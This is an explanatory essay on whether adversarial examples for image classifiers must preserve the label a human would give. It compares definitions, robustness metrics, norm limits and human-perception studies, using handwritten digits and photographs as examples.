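# Whether adversarial examples must keep the label a human would assign

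## What an adversarial example is and where the human label comes in

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker takes a photograph that the model recognises correctly and changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the model then reports a different object. Researchers make such inputs to attack models, to measure their worst-case behaviour and to train more robust ones.

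A model's answer can be wrong only if there is a right answer. For a photograph or a scanned digit, the right answer is the human label, the class that most people give the image when asked. Nearly all work on adversarial examples assumes that altering the image doesn't change this label. Definitions differ, and *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks, counts any input crafted to get an incorrect answer, whether or not the attacker started from an existing image. But the usual kind of adversarial example does start from an existing image and is assumed to keep its label.

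### The vocabulary, on a handwritten 3

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An image x of a 3 has 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a recorded label, y = 3. A classifier is a function f that maps any such image to one of ten digits. It classifies x correctly if f(x) = 3.

A perturbation is the change that turns x into an altered image x'. A norm measures the size of that change as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The perturbation limit, epsilon (ε), is the largest size an attack may use. With the L∞ norm and ε = 0.3, an attack may lighten or darken all 784 pixels, each by up to 0.3.

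We also need a function that gives the human label for any image, but nobody has one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this function as a labelling oracle O, where O(x) is the label people would give x, or "no class" if they would see no digit there. In their experiments, they approximated the oracle by showing images to a group of people and accepting a label when at least 70% agreed on it. The dataset records the label for the original 3 but not for x', which did not exist until the attack produced it.

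### What Szegedy and colleagues found

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked an image and a wrong class, then, with no fixed epsilon, searched for the smallest change in the L2 norm that would make the network output that class while keeping every pixel within its valid range. For the 3, that means looking for the nearest image the network classifies as, say, an 8. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They also made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, output "ostrich" for a series of unrelated images.

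For the digits, the direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Two of their small MNIST networks had test errors of about 1.6%, and adversarial distortion averaging roughly 0.06 per pixel reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, many times larger, made the digits barely readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a model. If a model scores a 784-pixel image by a weighted sum of its pixels, moving each pixel by 0.25, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the score by 196 times the average size of a weight, although no pixel changes much. When they tried this on a simple linear model that tells 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

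The claim that the altered 3 is still a 3 needs justification. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a small perturbation cannot change an image's object category, and a few pages later, more cautiously, that imperceptibly tiny perturbations do not normally change it. They printed the images for readers to judge. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their limit of 0.25 in a footnote, arguing that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, so changes within a range of width 0.5 should not matter, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This is a good argument for these black-and-white digits, but it is little help in judging what a limit of the same size would do to a colour photograph.

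### How the standard test works without a person

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies as originally labelled under the strongest attack tried within the limit. For the 3, an attack program searches the images within ε of x. If it finds any x' with f(x') ≠ 3, the model fails on x. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard on this procedure, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 4/255 for the larger ones of ImageNet. They point out that this figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where theirs failed.

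The comparison is between f(x') and y, the label of the original image, and nobody looks at x' to name the digit. Researchers assume that y still applies to x' because epsilon limits how much the image can change. Croce and colleagues write that researchers typically choose the allowed perturbations so that every altered image keeps y as its true label, and they take their own thresholds from earlier literature on that understanding. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, states the same premise, that small changes under the chosen measure do not change the true class. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "label propagation" for applying the original label to all nearby images.

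An attack may try thousands of candidate images for a single digit, and people cannot label them as the search runs. Tramèr and colleagues note that the broad definition of an adversarial example, any crafted input with f(x') ≠ O(x'), has proven hard to work with because it depends on the oracle. Substituting the original label y for O(x') makes the condition computable, and this works as long as the limit on the perturbation keeps the human label unchanged.

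Adversarial training, the most common defence, makes the same substitution. The developer perturbs the training images and pairs them with their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

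The inner part finds the perturbation δ that makes the loss L largest, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss. The label y is still that of the unaltered x. Goodfellow and colleagues described the method as replacing a human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. If some permitted δ turns the 3 into a 5, the rule labels that 5 as "3" and the model learns to give the same answer.

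Nor does a mathematical proof get around the problem. Certified robustness is a guarantee that a model's answer stays constant for every perturbation within some limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class turns up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

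$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Everything on the right-hand side describes the classifier and the noise. A certificate for the 3 can therefore be flawless as mathematics and also cover an image that people read as a 5, and Tramèr and colleagues produced such images for a published certified model.

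Researchers mostly still work this way. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting the share of correct answers over a range of perturbation limits instead of at one, which is more informative. But it scores every point on the curve against the original label, even at the largest limits, where that label is least reliable. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) gives a definition that uses a norm and an epsilon but no human label, and calls it often the most intuitive and widely accepted.

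Exceptions come in two kinds. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) uses synthetic data whose true label is, by construction, proportional to the input's coordinate along one known direction, so any change at right angles to that direction leaves the label exactly the same. With real data, someone has to check the labels. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade step-by-step mathematical reasoning, had three annotators check a sample of 500 altered solutions and dropped those whose labels were no longer correct.

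### Four things that can happen to the 3

Altering an input can change only the model's answer, only the human label, both, or neither. These four cases assume that the model classified the original correctly.

| | People still read a 3 | People now read a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **The model still answers 3** | Harmless perturbation. Faint grey specks appear around the digit, and nobody's answer changes. | Invariance-based adversarial example. A few altered strokes make a 5, and the model still answers 3. |
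| **The model's answer changes** | Sensitivity-based adversarial example. The digit carries faint noise, and the model answers 8. | Joint change. The strokes make a 5, and the model answers 5 (right) or 8 (wrong). |

The Szegedy result belongs in the lower left. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the upper right, where the model is too insensitive to a change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues show a real example in which changing 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but a model trained for robustness still classifies the image as a 3. Both failures have other names. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call sensitivity-based examples "fickle" and invariance-based ones "obstinate", and list "over-sensitive" and "over-stable" as synonyms.

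The standard test distinguishes only between the rows of this table. In the upper right, it compares 3 with 3 and passes a model that has misread a 5 as a 3. In the lower right, it fails the model whatever the new answer is. This is fair if the model answers 8, even though the test used the wrong label, but unfair if the model correctly answers 5. Any image in the right-hand column that a tester scores against the old label is an invalid adversarial example, and it can raise or lower a robustness score.

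Published definitions disagree about cases where both the human label and the model's answer change. Tramèr and colleagues define a sensitivity-based example by two conditions, that the model's answer changes and that the perturbation stays within ε. They state the unchanged human label only as an assumption behind the definition, so taken literally, the two conditions count a model as fooled even when it correctly answers 5 for an input that has become a 5. Jacobsen and colleagues require the new answer to differ from the oracle's, which excludes the correct answer of 5 but still includes a wrong answer of 8. Chen and colleagues exclude both by explicitly requiring that the oracle's label stay the same, O(x') = O(x), but they concede that common ways of constructing such examples do not guarantee this.

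The table also describes pairs of images, so the same altered image can be either kind of example, depending on the original. Suppose people read x' as a 5 and the model classifies it as a 3. It is an invariance-based example if the attacker started from a 3, and a sensitivity-based one if the attacker started from a clean 5 that the model had classified correctly. Jacobsen and colleagues treat the choice of starting point as the key difference between the two kinds when the size of the change is unlimited.

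In some images, people see no digit at all. The oracle can return "no class", but a ten-way classifier has to name a digit, so any answer it gives is wrong. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) deliberately creates such images by making the perturbation large while keeping the model's answer fixed. On CIFAR-10, the images become coloured noise, and the attacked model keeps its original answer every time, with close to full confidence. A second network, which Borji used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to about 49% accuracy. The direct human evidence is a five-person pilot, which is consistent with this result but too small to measure the gap between people and the model. Tramèr and colleagues exclude "no class" images from their definition of invariance-based examples, and it seems sensible to count them separately.

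### Unnoticeable, same content, same label

Authors often conflate three requirements for a perturbation. The first is that people cannot notice it. The second is that it preserves the content, so that a picture of a particular person is still clearly of that person. The third, which the standard test relies on, is only that it preserves the label. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) says that very small changes are mostly imperceptible and therefore carry no meaning, which moves from the first requirement to something like the other two in a single sentence. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which deals with medical scans, is more careful and treats imperceptibility as a requirement that many applications add to the norm limit.

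Gilmer and colleagues separate the demands by asking what an attacker needs. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match past an automatic copyright filter has to preserve the match, because viewers want to see that particular match, but they will tolerate odd cropping and a strange border. A spammer can use any wording that delivers the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where the attacker would need a change that nobody could detect, and did not find a compelling example.

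A thick grey line across the handwritten 3 is obvious to everyone, but the image still shows the same 3 in the same handwriting. Replacing that 3 with one in somebody else's handwriting removes the original content but keeps the label. Gilmer and colleagues tested an extreme case of label-preserving changes on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks its makers tried. They left every pixel in or near the pen strokes alone and changed the background freely. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. The changes were so large by any norm that a limit wide enough to allow them would also allow images of other digits.

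Requiring a change to be imperceptible is normally stricter than requiring it to preserve the label. If people cannot tell x' from x, they will nearly always give both the same label, but they will also give the same label after many changes they notice immediately. Borderline cases are the exception. If a 3 morphs into a 5 over several hundred images, each indistinguishable from the one before, people will call the first a 3 and the last a 5. The majority label must therefore switch between two neighbouring images that nobody can tell apart.

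A norm limit approximates all three demands but matches none of them exactly. Moving the whole 3 sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change to a person, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that for most images this change is large in every such norm. Tramèr's 20-pixel change is small by the L0 count, yet it changes the digit.

Anyone who makes or judges adversarial examples has to decide whether the purpose requires the human label to stay the same, how large a change to the input to allow, and when to ask people for the label instead of trusting that limit to preserve it. If the label has changed, they can discard the input, rescore it against its new label, or use it for something else, such as a counterfactual explanation, which shows someone a nearby input that the model would have classified differently.

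## Deciding whether a given purpose requires the label to stay the same

Suppose a tester has an altered image, the model's answer to it and the label people now give it. Whether the attack succeeded still depends on what the tester compares the model's answer with. The tester could use the model's answer to the original image, the new human label, or the new human label only if it matches the one people gave the original.

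### Three criteria, and a 3 that people now read as a 5

As before, x is the original image, x' the altered one, f the model and O the labelling oracle. The three comparisons give three criteria for a successful attack:

- Criterion A, a changed answer: f(x') ≠ f(x), with x' within ε of x. The model no longer gives the answer it gave before.
- Criterion B, a wrong answer: f(x') ≠ O(x'). The model disagrees with what people see in the altered image, whatever that image started out as.
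- Criterion C, a wrong answer with the label kept: f(x') ≠ O(x') and O(x') = O(x). The model disagrees with people, and people still see what they saw in the original.

Only A has the limit built in. Without it, A would be trivial, since swapping the 3 for a clean picture of an 8 also changes the answer. Some researchers add a limit to C as well.

Suppose an attacker alters the strokes of a 3 that the model classifies correctly, staying within ε, until people read it as a 5. The model might then answer 3, 5 or 8.

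| The model's answer to x' | A: has the answer changed? | B: is the answer wrong? | C: is it wrong, with the label kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No |

Under A, the correct answer 5 counts as a successful attack and the wrong answer 3 does not. B sorts all three answers the way a person would. C rejects every row because the label changed, even though two of the three answers are wrong. The standard test, which compares f(x') with the original label y, gives the same results as A here because the model classified the original input correctly.

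If people still read a 3 after the change, the three criteria no longer conflict, because an answer of 8 meets all of them and an answer of 3 meets none.

The definitions disagree in one other case, even when the label stays the same. Suppose the model misreads a clean 3 as an 8, and a faint perturbation makes it answer 3. The perturbation has corrected an error, but under A it counts as a successful attack. *Get Global Guarantees* asks whether the original image should then count as the adversarial point relative to the perturbed one, but keeps its definition.

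### The same criteria in published definitions

The broadest definition in common use states B in words. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) describe an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to make a model produce an incorrect output. This definition doesn't require an original image or limit the size of any change to one.

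Their working assumption is much narrower, though. Later in the same post, they argue that the no free lunch theorem doesn't show that every algorithm is equally vulnerable to attack. The theorem holds that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible datasets, and they say it doesn't apply because people who study adversarial examples assume that small perturbations should not change the class.

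*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the formal definitions by what each compares f(x') with. Its "prediction change" definition is A. Its "error region" definition is B, named for the region where the model is wrong, into which the attacker pushes the input. Its third definition, "corrupted instance", is f(x') ≠ O(x), the standard test. The name fits a model that must recover the original's label from only a corrupted copy.

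These definitions coincide when the model classifies the original inputs correctly and nearby inputs share a true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". They accept that both conditions hold in some natural settings, such as images that look alike to people, but not in general.

Diochnos and colleagues used a simple learning problem to show how much the definitions can disagree. An input is a random string of bits, and the true label is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true label depends on 5 bits, and a learning algorithm has produced a rule that requires those 5 and 95 others to be 1. On a random string, the rule almost always answers "no", which is usually correct. To change its answer, an attacker has to switch on every missing bit among the 100, which takes about 50 changes on average, so the rule looks very robust by criterion A.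 But two or three changes are usually enough to switch on the 5 bits that matter. The right answer is then "yes" while the rule still answers "no", so the rule is fragile by criterion B. Diochnos and colleagues found that FIND-S, a textbook algorithm, tends to produce rules like this one, which require too many bits.

This case is artificial, and the gap may be small on photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the definitions nearly equivalent in practice, because working classifiers are accurate and small perturbations almost never change the true label. This is a reasonable defence of using A with a small ε, but not with a large one.

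All of these definitions remain in use. *Random Logit Scaling*, a July 2026 paper on defending models against attackers who can see only their output scores, uses the plain form of A, defining an adversarial example by f(x') ≠ f(x) with no mention of a true label. Other papers include the label requirement. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) added an oracle, "often a group of human annotators", because the usual formula left out the human observer. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* extends the requirement to a model that also locates an object in a scan, so the position people perceive must stay the same along with the class. *SCOOTER* (2025) requires the label to stay the same in its definition of unrestricted adversarial examples.

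In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) separates "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't. Liu warns that researchers who confuse the definitions make claims that only seem to contradict each other.

### Why some researchers insist on the same label

A perfect model would agree with people on every possible image. If some 3 lies within ε of a 5, an attacker can change the 3 into the 5, and the model will correctly change its answer. Under both A and the standard test, this counts as a failure. Diochnos and colleagues point out that a perfect model could score badly on both, while under B its risk is zero, as it should be.

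Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues see this from the other side. They remark that B makes sense only for imperfect classifiers, and they recount a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that adversarial examples are inevitable even for perfect ones, provided that the classes are spread out widely enough in a space with many dimensions. The theorem uses A. But when a perfect model changes its answer, the right answer has changed too, so for perfect models the theorem describes how close the classes lie to one another. It doesn't describe any error. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that real image classes are much more tightly bunched than such theorems usually assume.)

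The well-known claim that a model must give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust comes from the same confusion, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018). If two nearby inputs have different true labels, a model that gets both right has to change its answer over the short distance between them, and anyone who measures robustness by that distance will call the model fragile. This happens more often as models become more accurate, so accuracy and robustness appear to trade off.

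Their remedy is a version of C. They introduce a reference classifier g, which for images is human vision. They call a perturbation adversarial only if it stays within ε, g gives the original and altered inputs the same class, and the model gives that class to the original but not to the altered input. They then consider minimising ordinary error plus λ times this adversarial risk. If g is a Bayes optimal classifier, meaning that no classifier has a lower error rate on the data, then every model that minimises the sum is also Bayes optimal, whatever the weight λ, which removes the trade-off. With the usual definition, they could prove this only under a margin condition, which requires that the true label practically never changes within ε of an input, and they show that the result can fail without it.

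The theorem assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, so it is weak evidence about how real networks behave. Suggala and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is still needed. If people's labels are not optimal for the data, a trade-off also returns between fitting the data and agreeing with people. The theorem does show that not every conceivable model must face the trade-off once changes that alter the right answer no longer count as successful attacks.

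A simpler example is an ε so large that the attacker may replace the image with any other. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the best model under the standard test is then a constant function, which gives every image the same answer. Under B, the best model is still the true labelling.

All of this is a strong argument against A at large limits but a much weaker one for C, because B handles the perfect model and the unlimited attacker equally well. The argument for C over B has to be about what caused the error. If x' is now a 5 and the model classifies it as an 8, this alone doesn't show whether the perturbation caused the error or the model would have misclassified any 5 written like that. C excludes such cases and keeps only perturbations that change the model's answer but not the label a human would assign, which is the evidence needed to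 claim that a model is oversensitive.

Versions of C differ on whether the model must classify the original correctly. Suggala and colleagues exclude originals that the model already got wrong, since these are ordinary errors. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the label stay the same and the model's answer be wrong, so a perturbation of zero counts as adversarial on an image that the model already misclassifies.

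Diochnos and colleagues describe Suggala's definition differently again, as requiring the model's new answer to differ from both the old label and the new one. With only two classes, the case Suggala and colleagues analyse, this still requires the label to stay the same, because only one class is left for both labels. With ten digits, the label can change. If a 3 has become a 5 and the model answers 8, the answer differs from both labels.

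### Why others would drop the requirement

If people read the image as a 5, then 3 and 8 are both wrong answers, and Criterion C discards both. It is hard to see why the attacker's starting image should make either answer acceptable.

Gilmer and colleagues adopt the broad definition for this reason. Their criterion is that an adversary supplied the input. They illustrate it with the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images, hoping the model will misclassify one. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because it misclassified some unaltered test images, and many defences made the attack easier by increasing that error rate. They also collected pictures that people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The pictures showed objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, as well as a dachshund in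 a hot dog costume.

The paper includes a partial dissent from Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors. He thinks that, for security, the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether they are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether many models share them. How to weigh such errors against ordinary ones depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a model hardened against perturbations was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the relevant kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a good reason to report errors caused by perturbations separately, but not to ignore other errors.

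A model can still do badly under B. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for random strings of 10,000 bits, any classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs becomes wrong on half of them if an attacker may change about 117 bits. Because they used B, these are all real errors. They acknowledge that the result covers random bits and not photographs.

### What an attacker needs people to see

In security, the attacker's goal determines which criterion applies. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five "action spaces", or sets of inputs an attacker may use. These spaces differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what a person must perceive afterwards.

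| Action space | Starts from a given input? | What people must perceive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Yes | No difference from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Yes | The same content, however visibly altered | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | No | Something that passes for a real input | Audio that manipulates a voice assistant while someone is listening |
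| Content-constrained input | No | Content of the required kind | Spam |
| Unconstrained input | No | Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view match needs C and more, because another match with the same label would not do. The pirate does not need a small ε, because the viewers are on the pirate's side. The same goes for someone trying to get intimate pictures past an automatic filter to harass a person. The viewers in this case are neither allies nor opponents, but the harassment fails unless the pictures clearly show that person.

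A spammer has no original message whose label the new one must keep, but the spammer's purpose fixes in advance the label a human should give the new message, which is "advertisement". Malware is similar, except that the program also has to work, and a human label can't show whether it does.

Attacks on voice assistants are the clearest case in which the attacker doesn't need to preserve the original label. The attacker wants a device in somebody's home to unlock a door or buy something without alarming the person in the room. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work that hid commands in noise listeners could not understand, and later work that altered clean recordings so slightly that the results were 99% similar to the originals. Either method works if the sound doesn't arouse suspicion, whether it began as a voicemail, an advertisement or nothing. The attacker needs the device to recognize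 "unlock the door" and the person not to, which is criterion B.

Even B may be more than the attacker needs. Gilmer and colleagues admit that the scenario is interesting only if somebody is there to hear the command and the device doesn't confirm it aloud. If the house is empty, a burglar could play a recording of a person clearly asking for the door to be unlocked. The device would understand the words as a person would and unlock the door. Similarly, in their stop sign example, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss the sign can knock it over, which takes less skill than designing a subtle sticker and works every time.

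At a checkpoint that admits only people on a list, the correct label is a person's identity, which people can get wrong. An attacker has to pass as one particular person, and Gilmer and colleagues think the best option would be a high-quality disguise that fools the guards as well as the camera. If the guards' opinion is the oracle, the model agrees with it and there is no error under B, even though the wrong person got in.

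So B is the sensible default for security, and C suits attackers whose audience wants the original content. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, is similarly flexible. Its *Craft Adversarial Data* describes the typical attack as one where a person perceives the data as unmodified, but adds that human perceptibility "may not always be a concern". Some of the effects it lists, such as making a model use as much energy as possible, don't involve a wrong label.

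### What a robustness score is supposed to measure

People can use a robustness score to support the claim that a model's answers are stable or the claim that they are correct. Muthukumar and colleagues define robust accuracy in the usual way, against the label of the original input, but say it measures stability rather than correctness. They think perfect robust accuracy under a norm limit might be neither achievable nor desirable, because a model that stays stable across too wide a range will give wrong answers wherever the true label changes within that range.

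Learning theorists call the standard test's criterion "constant in the ball" because the model must give the same answer for every input in the ball around x. They call B "exact in the ball". *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) notes that the constant version is easier to evaluate because it needs no label for x'.

*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends the constant version for problems where the classes are well separated, and the exact version where much of the data lies close to the boundary between classes. For digits, the choice depends on the limit ε as much as on the data, since two classes that are well separated at a small ε may overlap at a larger one.

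Pure stability, which is A, gives a different number again. Liu relates the two with a formula. For two equally common classes, let a be the model's ordinary accuracy and s the share of its answers that a perturbation leaves unchanged. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to change, the share of perturbed inputs on which the model gives the original label is

$$r = a\,s + (1-a)(1-s)$$

With a and s both at 0.9, r is 0.82, of which 0.81 comes from right answers that did not change and 0.01 from wrong answers that the perturbation happened to correct. If s is below one half, a more accurate model with the same s gets a lower r. A tester who reports s as "robustness" and another who reports r can therefore rank the same models differently even if neither has made a mistake.

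To make a claim about oversensitivity, the tester needs C. The standard test gives C if the model was right about the originals and people confirm that the label stays the same at the chosen ε. To make a claim about how often the model is wrong in the worst case, the tester needs B, which at large limits requires asking people what they see.

### Comparing a model with human vision

B is the natural criterion for a scientist who wants to know whether a model sees as people do, because that is a question about agreement. Testing for agreement doesn't require an original image, and using one can interfere with the test. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, note that when the limit on altering the image is large or absent, people and the model may both read the altered image as the new class. The model and people then agree, and the paper doesn't count this as a successful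 attack.

Golan and colleagues also found a way to search for model errors without human labels. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels until two models disagreed, for instance until one rated a 7 as present and a 3 as absent while the other did the reverse. Whatever people see in such an image, at least one of the models must be wrong. They took nine digit classifiers and made 20 of these images for each of the 36 possible pairs. They then mixed the resulting 720 images with 100 ordinary digits and asked 30 people to rate how likely it was that each digit was present. The raters could give every digit a likelihood of zero, which amounts to a "no class" answer that most classifiers lack.

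Many of the images that made two conventional classifiers disagree were meaningless to people, which counts against both models. A classifier that learns to generate images of each digit predicted the human ratings best, though no model explained them fully. Neither A nor C could have produced this comparison, because noise has no original label to keep.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also began with noise. They adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat, and then estimated how many dimensions such images span. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, they span about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class span roughly 10 to 20, depending on the method. The network therefore confidently labels as cats a vast range of images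 in which people would see no cat, and these are errors under B. For robust accuracy, however, they scored networks against the original label at the usual limit of 8/255. Across 18 networks, those whose high-confidence images spanned fewer dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy. Each criterion suits its half of the study, because only the attacked photographs have an original label.

### Explaining a model's answer

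A counterfactual explanation needs criterion A, including the limit, since a distant image would reveal little about why the model gave its answer. The model's new answer can be correct. If altering a few strokes turns the 3 into an image that both people and the model classify as a 5, the attack fails under B and C, but the image may show very clearly how this model distinguishes a 3 from a 5. Some researchers treat misclassification as what distinguishes an adversarial example from a counterfactual.

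Faint noise that makes the model answer 8 while people still see a 3 also meets criterion A. The resulting explanation is true of the model, but a person comparing the original and altered images sees two identical 3s. Criterion A doesn't distinguish this change from one that people can see, so anyone who uses it to find explanations still has to check what people see.

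## Choosing a limit on how far an input may be changed

Criterion A, the standard test and some versions of criterion C need a limit ε. To set it, a tester chooses a way to measure changes and then the largest change allowed. The limit has to be small enough that people still give x' the label they gave x, but large enough to include changes that a good model ought to withstand.

### The norms and the usual limits

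Let δ be the change x' − x, and δᵢ the change to a single value, meaning one greyscale pixel or one of the red, green and blue values of a colour pixel. In symbols, the three norms are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

An L0 limit lets an attacker do anything at all in a few places, while an L∞ limit allows a little everywhere. An L2 limit allows either, as long as the squares add up to no more than ε². (For colour images, some authors count changed pixels for L0 and others count changed values, so one attack can have two L0 sizes that differ by a factor of up to three.)

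| Dataset | Values per image | Usual L∞ limit | Largest L2 size this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 = 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, at a common size | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 6.1 |

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks at these MNIST and CIFAR-10 limits, and both are still in use. Croce and colleagues set the limit for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 at 0.5, and their leaderboard has no L0 category. Each of the two CIFAR-10 limits allows some changes that the other doesn't. The L∞ limit allows changes with an L2 size more than three times as large as 0.5, but the L2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as the L∞ limit allows.

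Many researchers choose these limits out of habit. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

### Two changes of the same size

Suppose an attacker changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 8/255. The L2 size of this change is

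$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 12.2$$

Now suppose the attacker changes only a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, moving each of its 588 values by 0.5. This is always possible, since dark values can rise by 0.5 and light ones can fall by 0.5. The L2 size is

$$\sqrt{588} \times 0.5 \approx 12.1$$

If the signs are random, the first change is faint noise, and the photograph still shows what it did before. The second change is a patch that affects only 0.4% of the picture but can cover a small bird or a distant traffic light. An L2 limit of 12.2 allows both changes. An L∞ limit of 8/255 would rule out the patch, and an L0 limit of 600 values would rule out the noise.

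An L2 limit of ε lets an attacker change (ε/a)² values by a each. With a = 0.5, a limit of 12.2 allows changes to about 595 values, while the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 allows a change to only one. The danger from patches therefore depends heavily on the limit chosen.

Tramèr and colleagues made a similar comparison with real photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of size 22. Random noise of the same sizes was imperceptible. They point out that every dataset with small objects has this problem. L∞ limits have a similar problem, because the arrangement of a change matters as well as its size. They cite work in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, while random noise of that size was meaningless.

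### What people saw within a limit

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested with 399 people whether changes with a small norm preserve the label a human would assign. Each person sorted 25 small images into ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw ordinary adversarial examples that fooled a network, and a third saw images with changes of about the same size that the researchers had designed to mislead both people and the network. Nobody saw more than one version of an image, so people couldn't use the original as a clue.

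For the L0 study, a member of the team edited 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor. For the other two studies, an algorithm altered 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, making their visual structure as similar as possible to the originals for the second group and as different as possible for the third. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

| Norm and size of change | People | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Made to mislead people |
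|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The altered digits had plainly become other digits. A majority vote matched the original label for none of them, and people were about as confident as they had been about unaltered digits. The results for photographs are harder to interpret because average confidence fell from above 4 to about 3 on a five-point scale, and people had to choose one of the ten classes even if they saw none of them. Some of the lost accuracy may come from images that had become unrecognizable rather than acquired a new label.

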